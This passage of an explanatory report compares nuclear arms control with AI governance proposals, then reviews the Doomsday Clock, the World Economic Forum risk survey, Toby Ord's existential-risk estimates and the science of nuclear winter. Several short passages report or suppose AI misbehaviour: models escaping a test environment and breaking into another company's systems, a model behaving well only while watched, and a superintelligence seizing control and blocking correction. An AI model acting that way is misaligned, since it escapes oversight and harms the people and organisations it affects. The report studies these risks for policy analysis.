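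Governments therefore managed the nuclear danger by reducing and monitoring it, but they never removed it. If all these measures halved a yearly risk of war from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of a war within a century would fall from 63% to 39%. That would be a great achievement, but the world would still be very dangerous. The gains can also be lost. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals.

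### Planning for an AI crisis

*The Scramble*, an essay posted on an internet forum, predicts that a president who becomes seriously worried about superintelligence will face a crisis like that of October 1962. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to come into force, but the essay expects the main decisions about AI to take two to four weeks and to fall to a small group of advisers with poor information. That group would aim for an interim deal with China lasting about three months, and leave a durable agreement for later. The interim deal would restrict the largest data centres so that nobody could train an AI capable of recursive self-improvement, which means doing the research needed to build better AI.

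*The Scramble* assumes that the two countries would check the interim deal with spies, satellites and inspectors, because a president in a hurry would not trust unfamiliar technology. Fewer than 100 people now work full-time on how to verify limits on advanced AI, and the essay predicts that this number will grow a hundredfold or more once governments become alarmed. Until then, it recommends that those people prepare tools governments already understand and draft the memo the president will need, leaving most of the elaborate cryptographic methods for later.

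The 1962 settlement is a partial model for an AI agreement. Castro refused to admit inspectors, so American ships and aircraft photographed the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet ships. But American intelligence had missed the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, and a similarly undetected data centre could undo an AI deal. Khrushchev also needed only one order to send the missiles home, whereas a pause in AI development would have to hold for months while both sides had reasons to cheat.

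In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) also expect a crisis to come before any serious agreement. The United States has little wish to constrain its own industry, and China cannot accept inspections that open its models to outsiders. A disaster could change both countries' calculations for a while. Their nuclear example is the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, which led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 similarly led to new international rules for banks.

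The authors do not want a crisis, and they cite COVID-19 as a warning that one can also produce a disjointed response. They find that crises lead to better rules when institutions, experts and monitoring systems are already in place. They therefore recommend drafting treaties in advance, with agreed limits on what AI may do, and giving national AI safety institutes formal powers to act in an emergency. They also recommend private channels between governments, like the Cold War hotline.

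The test ban is good evidence for preparing drafts, since diplomats could hardly have finished it in two weeks without the years of work behind them. The larger difficulty is that, although governments were able to learn from Chernobyl and the bank failures, they might be frightened into an AI treaty only by a disaster so large that none of them could sign it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws on a different part of nuclear history, mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower attacks because the other would survive long enough to destroy it in return. The paper proposes an AI version called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, beginning with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data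 centres. Knowing this, no country would make the attempt. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening American industry.

Under mutual assured destruction, states retaliate against a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state would have to act before its rival finishes building an AI system, even though the rival can develop it gradually and in secret. In this respect MAIM is closer to the air strikes that Kennedy's advisers wanted in 1962, which might have missed some of the missiles.

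*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but doubts that it could stop AI progress for good, even if it delayed the most advanced systems. Deterrence also carries a risk of military escalation. If developers made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike. The stand-off would then become dangerously unstable, and a policy meant to reduce the risk from AI could raise the risk of nuclear war.

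### Calls for an inspected treaty

Other proposals would have rivals agree to monitoring. In June 2026 the historian Ferguson called for a new détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. The same month, Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argued for an outright ban. That autumn, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to discuss slowing the development of the most advanced AI.

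*Proving the Negative* describes a narrower agreement. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and undeclared runs would be forbidden. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, which a joint secretariat would compare with inventories of chips. Both countries could keep developing AI, but each would have warning of what the other was doing. Panda thinks technical work on verification should start now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and proposes exchanges between experts. *The Scramble* instead advises postponing elaborate verification methods, but the warheads that American intelligence missed in 1962 are a reason to agree with Panda.

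Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from AI's potential to greatly increase a state's power, which would also tempt a rival to cheat on an agreement.

### Testing the comparison

An AI model is harder to monitor than a missile because it is a file that somebody can copy, not a large object that a satellite can photograph. Help Net Security adds that a model has no external sign comparable to the neutrons that revealed an SS-20 missile. Defenders of a treaty reply that inspectors can monitor the hardware. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity.

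This reply works for new models, but it does not help recover models that people have already copied. Inspection is also difficult because the same data centre may serve shops, scientists and soldiers. *Proving the Negative* compares such a data centre to a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and notes that the treaty against biological weapons still has no standing inspection system. Better methods could also make a fixed limit on computation obsolete. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a permitted run could achieve what once took eight times the limit.

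Two governments settled the Cuban crisis, whereas private companies lead AI development. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* points out that the heads of a few firms can each decide to release a model to the public, a step with no equivalent for nuclear weapons. But governments can regulate companies, and nearly all the leading AI companies are in the United States or China. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, say that governing AI at home is the more urgent task. The United States has mostly declined to do so thus far. An executive order of June 2026 asked some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

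Having few players may also be a temporary advantage. The American company Anthropic's Mythos model is exceptionally good at finding security flaws, and Ferguson cites the company's estimate that others would match it within 6 to 18 months. Some of them would be outside any government's control. By contrast, the superpowers had years to organise a nuclear club before many countries could build a bomb.

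Nuclear weapons also need somebody to use them. Persuasion argues that superintelligent systems would be agents with aims of their own, so an agreement between governments might not bind the systems they feared. AI has already acted in small ways where nobody wanted it to. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models* reports that two OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A model might also behave well only while inspectors are watching.

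It would be best to apply the treaty before anyone builds a superintelligence, because inspectors can count chips without predicting what a finished model will do. An AI that nobody controls is also no use to the country that built it, so rivals share an interest in not building it, which they lacked with missiles. But this works only if both governments believe they would lose control, because a government that expects to keep control will want superintelligence for itself.

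The danger of AI is itself in dispute. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everybody what an atomic bomb does. In their essay in Minval Politika, Panda and LaRoche say that AI has had no comparable event, and that the recent escapes from test environments caused too little harm to keep up political pressure for long. They think waiting for an event like Hiroshima would be too dangerous. The bargain in *Proving the Negative* partly avoids this dispute, because two governments can both dislike surprises even if they disagree about whether superintelligence would kill everyone. They would find it much harder to agree on a ban.

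The most serious difference is that the nuclear agreements eventually depended on a rough balance. Once each superpower could destroy the other, a few hundred more missiles changed little, so both could accept limits. A country that is ahead in AI may refuse limits in the hope of a lasting advantage. Ferguson replies that China has good reason to negotiate now because it is behind and fears an American attack. But in his own account of the Cold War, the Soviets refused to discuss limits because they were behind.

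Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that the race has a finish line. Rivals can copy advances, and the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. If that is right, the two countries may reach a balance of their own, but they would first have to agree on how far behind China is. Asia Society estimates that Chinese models are two to three months behind in capability, while *The Scramble* guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to catch up if the United States stopped. A government that believes the lower estimate has much less to lose by signing an agreement than one that believes the higher one.

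## The Doomsday Clock and the World Economic Forum survey: rankings by judgement

Every January, two organisations publish assessments of the world's dangers. Both rely on the judgement of informed people rather than estimates of probability. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded by Manhattan Project scientists, sets the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents the end of civilisation. The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, asks more than a thousand people to rate 33 risks. In 2026, the Bulletin put nuclear weapons at the centre of its warning, but the Forum's respondents ranked nuclear, chemical and biological weapons 28th among risks over the next two years.

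### How the Bulletin sets the Clock

The Clock began in 1947 as a magazine cover. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the hand at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good to her there. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* recounts that the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, first moved the hand in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. He made every later change until he died in 1973, consulting colleagues, and the Bulletin's directors then took over. A Science and Security Board of specialists now decides each year where to set the hand, after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

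Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told CNN (2018) that the board compares the present with the year before and with the whole period since 1947. The physicist Daniel Holz, who chairs the board, described its method in February 2026 to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Specialists in each field write papers on what has changed and present them to the others, and the whole board then talks until it agrees on a time. "There's no math involved," Holz said. The board publishes a single time for all the threats, so it does not rank them against each other.

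For decades the clock's time referred almost entirely to nuclear war, although the editors also mentioned resource crises in 1980. In 2007 the board added climate change and new technologies, especially in the life sciences. The hand last moved away from midnight in 2010, partly because of a climate conference in Copenhagen. The board added disinformation to its stated reasons in 2018, and AI now dominates the category it calls disruptive technologies.

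The additions make old and new settings hard to compare. In 2018 the board set the clock to two minutes to midnight, the same as in 1953. In an interview reprinted as Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), Bronson explained that the board thought the world was as dangerous as it had been in 1953. But the 1953 setting covered only nuclear weapons. If the total danger was the same in 2018 and included climate change, the nuclear danger must have been smaller than in 1953. The board did not suggest in its warnings that it was.

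### Four settings compared

| Date | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | 7 minutes | No change during the Cuban crisis |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in arsenals |
| January 2026 | 85 seconds | Hostile great powers and failing cooperation |

Critics often cite the Clock's setting during the Cuban missile crisis. *'Doomsday Clock' Will Remain Unchanged Under Biden*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, contrasts the seven minutes to midnight of October 1962 with the much later times of recent years. Seven minutes is 420 seconds, so the hand is now about five times closer to midnight than it was then. Kennedy put the odds of war that month at between one in three and even. Five times either figure is more than 100%, so the Clock can't be a scale of probability.

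The Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because the worst of the crisis lasted thirteen days and the Clock was a drawing on a magazine. But the next change, in 1963, moved it five minutes further from midnight. The Clock follows treaties, arsenals and relations between governments, which change over years, so it can miss a sudden crisis completely. Those conditions are worth watching because they affect how likely a crisis is and how well governments handle one, but they are only part of the risk.

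Langsdorf's original design showed only the last 15 minutes before midnight, so in 1991 the board had to place the hand outside it. As the hand got closer to midnight, the board began counting in seconds in 2020, and in 2025 it moved the hand by only one second. Since 1947 the hand has moved forward 19 times and back eight times.

### The warning of January 2026

On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Doomsday Clock four seconds closer to midnight, the closest it has ever been. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), the board mainly blames political leaders, above all in the United States, Russia and China, for giving up on cooperation.

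The board begins with nuclear weapons. Its companion paper, *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), describes three conflicts in 2025 that could have escalated. Russia continued to make thinly veiled nuclear threats over Ukraine. India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours in May, with drones and missiles. In June, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and it remains unclear what happened to more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs. China is adding warheads quickly, and the United States is planning a missile shield called Golden Dome, which the board expects will provoke rivals into building more missiles. Some American allies in Europe and Asia are discussing nuclear weapons of their own.

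On climate change, the board reports that carbon dioxide has reached 150% of its pre-industrial level and that heat killed more than 60,000 people in Europe for the third time in four years. It calls government policy "profoundly destructive" and aims most of its criticism at the United States. Holz told Shapira that climate change alone is not on the level of a full nuclear war over the coming decades. He worries more that shortages and migration will start wars, so for him climate change is largely a risk factor. The board does not list biodiversity loss as a threat in its own right.

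The board's newest biological fear is mirror life, meaning cells built from mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms. Natural predators and immune systems might be unable to stop such cells from spreading. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 scientists from nine countries warned against doing so. The board also fears that AI will help people design new pathogens, and that the United States is losing the public health staff it would need in a pandemic. According to Holz, the biologists usually give the most frightening presentation of the meeting.

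The board worries mostly about how people use AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) warns that armed forces are bringing AI into command and control. The head of the American nuclear forces has said that a human will always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI may be part of the systems that advise that person. The board thinks that even if a human makes the final decision, relying too heavily on a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect would be dangerous. It adds that AI-made falsehoods make it harder for societies to deal with all the other threats.

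Neither document mentions misalignment or superintelligence. When Shapira raised this, Holz, who chairs the board, replied that it does discuss misalignment, which is one reason for the growing concern about AI. He personally estimated a 10% to 20% chance that people lose control of a superintelligent AI by 2050, but was unsure what would happen afterwards. As recently as February 2024, Bronson had said that the board was not yet convinced AI was an existential risk.

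Holz explains that the board prefers to judge what has happened over the past year, and that history makes nuclear risk easier to estimate. Relying on past events is a reasonable way to keep out speculation, but it makes the board more likely to underrate new dangers, especially those that would give little warning before becoming irreversible.

### Nuclear arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February, nine days after the board's announcement. It allowed each country to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending the data the treaty required (Fox News, *No limits, no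 inspections*, 2026).

The expiry in February therefore ended two limits that both governments said they were still observing, although the system for checking them had already broken down. That makes the expiry less of a turning point than it looked, but neither government now has a legal reason to hold back while it guesses what the other is building.

President Vladimir Putin of Russia had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. American officials argue that a treaty with Russia alone makes little sense now, and that New START left out Russia's many short-range weapons. China had over 600 warheads by early 2026, up from about 200 in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The United States and Russia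 have roughly 4,000 each, and China refuses to accept limits while it is so far behind. Russia says that if China joins, Britain and France should too.

The US-Russia arms control talks that both governments called urgent in February had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). According to an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). That statement does not itself limit warheads or provide for inspections. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the same sentence in 1985, two years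 before they signed the INF Treaty.

### What the Forum asks, and whom

The World Economic Forum's threshold for a risk is much lower than the Bulletin's. *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) defines a global risk as anything that would harm a significant proportion of the world's economic output, population or natural resources, and its list includes inflation and labour shortages.

For its *Global Risks Perception Survey 2025-2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum collected 1,564 responses from its own network between 12 August and 22 September 2025, and used 1,302 of them. Of the respondents, 38% came from business, 24% from universities, 13% from civil society, and 10% each from governments and international organisations. They are well informed, but few are likely to specialise in nuclear war or AI safety.

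Respondents chose the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026". They then scored the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk over two years and over ten, from 1 (low) to 7 (high), and the Forum ranked the risks by their average scores.

| Risk | Chose it as the likeliest crisis of 2026 | Rank, two years | Rank, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 18% | 1 | 19 |
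| Misinformation and disinformation | 7% | 2 | 4 |
| Societal polarisation | 7% | 3 | 9 |
| Extreme weather | 8% | 4 | 1 |
| Armed conflict between states | 14% | 5 | 12 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 2% | 24 | 3 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 1% | 26 | 2 |
| Infectious diseases | 1% | 27 | 22 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 1% | 28 | 20 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 4% | 30 | 5 |

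Geoeconomic confrontation means using tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals. AI rises from 30th to fifth between the two horizons, and no other risk climbs further. Biodiversity loss has the largest increase in severity score.

AI's ranking has barely changed between editions. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2025* (2025) ranks it 31st among risks over the next two years, compared with 29th in the 2024 edition. In the ten-year ranking, it rose from sixth in the 2025 edition to fifth in 2026. For three years running, respondents have seen AI as a serious but not imminent problem. The latest answers date from the summer of 2025, so they cannot reflect later developments in AI.

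### Reading the ranks

"Likely impact" could mean how bad a risk would be if it happened, or how much harm it will probably do. Respondents must have mostly used the second meaning, because otherwise it is hard to see why they ranked nuclear, chemical and biological weapons 19 places below pollution over the two-year horizon, and one place above a shortage of skilled workers.

Such a question obscures existential risks. Suppose somebody thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone within ten years and will otherwise do almost no harm. Scoring the first outcome 7 and the second 1 gives a probability-weighted average of 1.3, which is lower than the score for a certain but minor nuisance. A respondent who scored only the worst case would give AI a 7, but could give a deep recession the same score because the scale stops there.

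The ranking also depends on the statistic used. AI came eighth when respondents named the most likely crisis of 2026, with about 50 people choosing it, but 30th when the Forum averaged their scores for the next two years. This is probably partly because opinion on AI is divided. A worried minority can give a risk a high rank when each respondent picks only one, but the majority's lower scores bring down its average.

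The ranking also depends on how the Forum divides risks into entries. Environmental harm is split into several, five of which are in the top ten over ten years. Respondents who feared nuclear war had to choose between armed conflict and a category that also includes chemical and biological hazards. A list with one entry for the environment and one for nuclear war would have produced a different top ten from the same opinions.

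The two-year ranks also change with current events. Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to first after a year of tariff disputes. Biodiversity loss fell from 21st to 26th, although ecosystems had not meaningfully recovered. The severity scores of all the environmental risks also went down, so biodiversity loss did not fall only because other risks moved above it. The ten-year ranks are steadier, and extreme weather has now come first three times in a row.

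Research on risk perception helps explain some of this. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described how dread and unfamiliarity shape people's view of a hazard. Dread is stronger when people feel they have no control over something that could kill many at once. A hazard is unfamiliar when it is new, hard to observe or slow to cause harm. Laypeople's sense of risk followed dread most closely, while experts' ratings tended to follow expected annual deaths. Neither way of judging risk works very well for existential risks, because a catastrophe that has never happened has no annual death toll, and a new danger may inspire little dread while it still feels controllable. Many people know AI mainly as a useful program they can close, which may be part of why it ranks so low in the two-year ranking. Nuclear weapons inspire plenty of dread, but they are familiar after eighty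 years.

Among the general public, even extinction can seem less pressing than everyday problems, as Coleman and colleagues found in their American poll.

### The case for a warning

The Forum states that its report "does not offer predictions", and Holz says the Clock is not predictive either. The Forum's managing director, Saadia Zahidi, calls the report "an early warning system" in Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026). Bronson told Esquire Singapore that the Clock's purpose is to get people involved, and that it works because it is simple and blunt. She said that to set it, experts have to put aside all nuance and decide whether things are getting better or worse.

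This is a fair answer to the complaint that the Clock's 85 seconds doesn't correspond to any measured quantity. The Clock has kept nuclear war in the news for decades, and the board publishes its reasons, so readers can judge them. But a warning system should respond when danger rises or falls. The Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, and the survey's two-year rankings shift with the previous year's news. Neither helps a government decide whether to spend its next billion on preventing pandemics or on AI safety.

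Holz is trying to write the board's reasoning as an equation. He told Shapira that his estimates for each danger look reasonable individually, but that even mild links between the dangers change the total radically. He personally thinks the chance that civilisation ends within about a century, from any cause, is most likely 30% to 50%, and he would be shocked if it were below 20%.

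## Toby Ord's table of existential risks

Holz's guess of 30% to 50% covers every way civilisation might end. The best-known attempt to give each danger its own probability is a table in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord estimates the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next century |
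|---|---|
| AI with goals its makers did not intend | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human making | 1 in 30 |
| Other known dangers of human making, such as permanent tyranny | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million |
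| Exploding stars | 1 in 1 billion |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

AI makes up more than half of the total risk in Ord's table, and he thinks it is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. He puts the risk from dangers nobody has thought of yet at more than 30 times the risk from nuclear war.

### Where the figures come from

Ord could estimate the risk from natural dangers using humanity's record of survival, which spans about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had a 1 in 100 chance of wiping us out each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about 1 in 500 million. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 per century, it would be about 82%. This argument has the weakness Bostrom pointed out, since only a species that survived can look back on its record. But Ord also compares humans with other species, including many that died out. A typical mammal species lasts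 about a million years, which again suggests a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century.

AI and engineered viruses have no such record, so Ord's figures for them are his own judgement. The figures allow for how people will respond, and would be higher if he expected nobody to take the dangers more seriously than in 2020.

Ord warns in the caption that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an essay on an internet forum, finds this surprisingly confident for such a subject. One reader replied that rounding alone could account for the factor of three, because rounding to the nearest power of ten can change a figure by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2. If the factor does come from rounding, it allows for little error in Ord's judgement itself.

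### From nuclear war to existential catastrophe

Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war looks low beside Hellman's yearly odds, which add up to a 2% to 39% chance of full-scale war over a century. The two are compatible if few such wars would be existential catastrophes. Ord's figure means that about one full-scale war in 20 would be existential if the chance of war is 2%, or about one in 390 if it is 39%. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explained that he had not rated the risk higher because nobody knows of a scientific pathway from all-out war with today's arsenals to human extinction, and he knew of no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation.

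Nuclear winter is the closest thing to a pathway from nuclear war to existential catastrophe. Explosions over cities start fires for kilometres around, and these can merge into a firestorm that drives soot high into the air. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that the height is crucial because rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere. There is no rain in the stratosphere, the layer above the clouds, so soot there can block sunlight for years. The soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which lifts the soot higher. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, the cooling would begin within weeks, affect both hemispheres and be at its worst two to three years after the war.

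In the journal *Nature Food*, the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated the resulting famine. They simulated several amounts of soot in a climate model, then used the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight to calculate losses of crops, livestock and fish.

| War | Soot | Killed directly | Without food two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
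| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade stops and that each country shares out its remaining food to keep as many people alive as possible. They did not account for farmers switching to hardier crops, which would save some lives, or for fighting over food, which would cause more deaths.

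Even the largest of these wars leaves more than two billion people alive. In his book, Ord points to New Zealand and south-eastern Australia, which are unlikely targets and would cool less because they are near the sea. He finds it hard to see why they would not survive with most of their technology and institutions intact.

Surviving there would still take some preparation. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* found that wheat and carrots were the mix of frost-resistant crops that would feed New Zealand from the least land if all trade stopped. The frost-resistant crops the country already grows would fall 26% short of feeding everyone even without a nuclear winter, and 71% short in a severe one. These figures leave out meat and milk, which New Zealand produces mainly for export and which would probably still feed many people. Fuel, fertiliser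 and spare parts might be harder to replace.

A chain of four invented chances shows how a likely and terrible war can still have a small existential probability.

| Step | Chance, given the step before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war this century | 20% | 20% |
| A severe nuclear winter | 50% | 10% |
| Organised society fails everywhere, New Zealand included | 10% | 1% |
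| The survivors die out or never rebuild | 10% | 0.1% |

The result matches Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000, although he did not publish these steps. If the nuclear winter killed five billion people, the expected death toll would be at least 500 million. Ord gives AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and if that catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 800 million. Nuclear war and AI therefore have similar expected death tolls, even though Ord's estimate of existential risk is a hundred times higher for AI.

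The last two steps in the chain have the least evidence. If each were 30% instead of 10%, the existential risk would be 0.9%, nine times Ord's figure. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, which combines forecasts from the website Metaculus with personal guesses, gives nuclear war about ten times as much weight relative to other dangers as Ord does. It gives AI a similar weight to Ord's.

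### How much would the cities burn?

The famine estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a four-decade dispute over whether a nuclear war would cause severe cooling. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found that it would, while those at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, have mostly doubted it.

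In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker, because smoke from its enemy's burning cities would spread around the world. Edward Teller of Livermore called him a propagandist. Teller did not deny that the climate might cool, but he thought the uncertainties were too great for anyone to know whether it would.

In 2018 a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner simulated a fire in suburban Atlanta and found that little of its soot rose high enough to stay aloft for long. Alan Robock and other nuclear winter researchers replied that a suburb has much less to burn than the dense centre of an Indian or Pakistani city. Ross argues that institutional interests have shaped such judgements, since a severe nuclear winter would weaken the case for a first strike. This possible bias is a reason to check the assumptions on each side, but it isn't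 evidence about how cities burn.

The latest official assessment is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered. Its committee did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and in how people would respond. Past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials have changed. A blast wave can put flames out, or leave rubble that smoulders and starts new fires. Nobody knows how much of the rising soot would be removed by rain. But, as Ross notes, the studies the committee reviewed largely agree that if a great deal of soot reached the stratosphere, the whole planet would cool substantially.

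The committee also thought countries would be more likely to use around half their arsenals than all of them, and the largest war it proposed for future modelling has 2,000 warheads. Xia and colleagues' estimate of more than five billion deaths is for a war with 4,400 warheads, more than twice as many.

*Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026) reports on newer work by Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues, who modelled a limited nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. They found that the northern hemisphere would cool by about 1 °C in the first year, with drops of up to 5 °C in parts of Russia, and that the disruption would last about six years. Roughly 40% of the long-lived radioactive material would come down in the southern hemisphere, which would make the refuges Ord had in mind less safe. But this work does not settle the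 matter, because the model starts with five million tonnes of soot already in the stratosphere, which is the point in dispute.

Brian Toon, who has studied nuclear winter since the 1980s, was due to lecture on its uncertainties at Stanford in October 2026. CISAC's announcement of the lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), gives death estimates ranging from nobody to everybody on Earth. A 21-member United Nations panel will report in 2027 on the first UN study of its kind since 1988.

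Whether full-scale war would bring a severe winter greatly affects the number of deaths but affects Ord's ranking much less. In the invented chain above, expected deaths would be about a billion if a severe winter were certain to follow full-scale war, and about 70 million if it were certain not to. But even if the winter were certain, the existential risk would rise only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, which would still put nuclear war far below AI.

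### The AI estimate

Ord broke down his figure for AI in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and about a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future, which multiply to 10%.

The 50% was roughly in line with what AI researchers expected at the time. The 20% has much less support, because it combines several judgements. For the outcome to occur, developers would have to fail to give the system the goals they intended, and the system would have to be able to take power, be impossible to stop in time, and cause a permanent loss. Reasonable people could put the chance of each of these four conditions, given the ones before, at two in three or at one in three. Two in three gives a result of about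 20%, while one in three gives just over 1% and would reduce Ord's 1 in 10 to about 1 in 160.

The chance of recovery explains much of the gap between Ord's estimates for AI and nuclear war. Nobody would be trying to stop the survivors of a nuclear war from rebuilding, but a superintelligence that had taken control would have a strong reason to stop people from regaining it.

It is also unclear which AI catastrophes Ord's 1 in 10 figure includes. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists several possibilities, such as an AI that obeys a dictator or one that makes a fatal mistake while trying to follow its instructions. Ord wrote mainly about a system that seizes control, but he also mentioned deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power to machines. If the figure covers only a seizure of control, his estimate for AI as a whole should be higher.

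Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, argued that Ord had overstated the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. He focused on these two because together they account for most of Ord's total of 1 in 6.

### Why biodiversity loss has no line

Ord counts biodiversity loss under "other environmental damage", along with overpopulation and the exhaustion of essential resources. He could not find a convincing way that the loss of species could end humanity. He reports, for example, that world crop production would fall by only 3% to 8% if every pollinating animal disappeared. That would be a disaster for many farmers and for people's diets, but most staple grains are pollinated by wind or pollinate themselves.

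Ord put the risk from "other environmental damage", the category that includes biodiversity loss, at 1 in 1,000, the same as nuclear war and climate change. He did so largely because the damage could have effects nobody has foreseen, so the figure mostly reflects how little is known about those effects. The category covers several problems, so his estimate for biodiversity loss alone would have to be lower.

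The table also leaves out risk factors, which raise existential risk indirectly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's example of a war between great powers, which might push governments into building and using new weapons. In his book, Ord guesses that the possibility of such a war adds more than one percentage point to existential risk this century. That is over ten times the risk he assigns to nuclear war in the table, so anyone who reads only the table will underestimate how much he thinks peace matters. Biodiversity loss might also do more harm as a risk factor, through hunger and conflict, than as a direct cause of catastrophe.

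### Ord's later views

In February 2024 Ord reviewed what had changed since he finished the book. He gave no new figures, because he had rounded the old ones so heavily that no risk had changed enough to alter them, but he did say whether the risks were rising or falling.

Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen because the world was no longer on course for the worst of the standard emissions scenarios, and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds. They had long expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to cause between 1.5 °C and 4.5 °C of warming, with about a 1 in 6 chance of more. The newer range was 2.5 °C to 4 °C, with only a 5% chance of more than 5 °C. Ord points out that people had acted to lower emissions, whereas the climate's response had never been as dangerous as he feared. A commenter on the forum copy of *The Precipice Revisited*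 objects that scientists now expect serious damage at lower temperatures than before, which could cancel some of the improvement.

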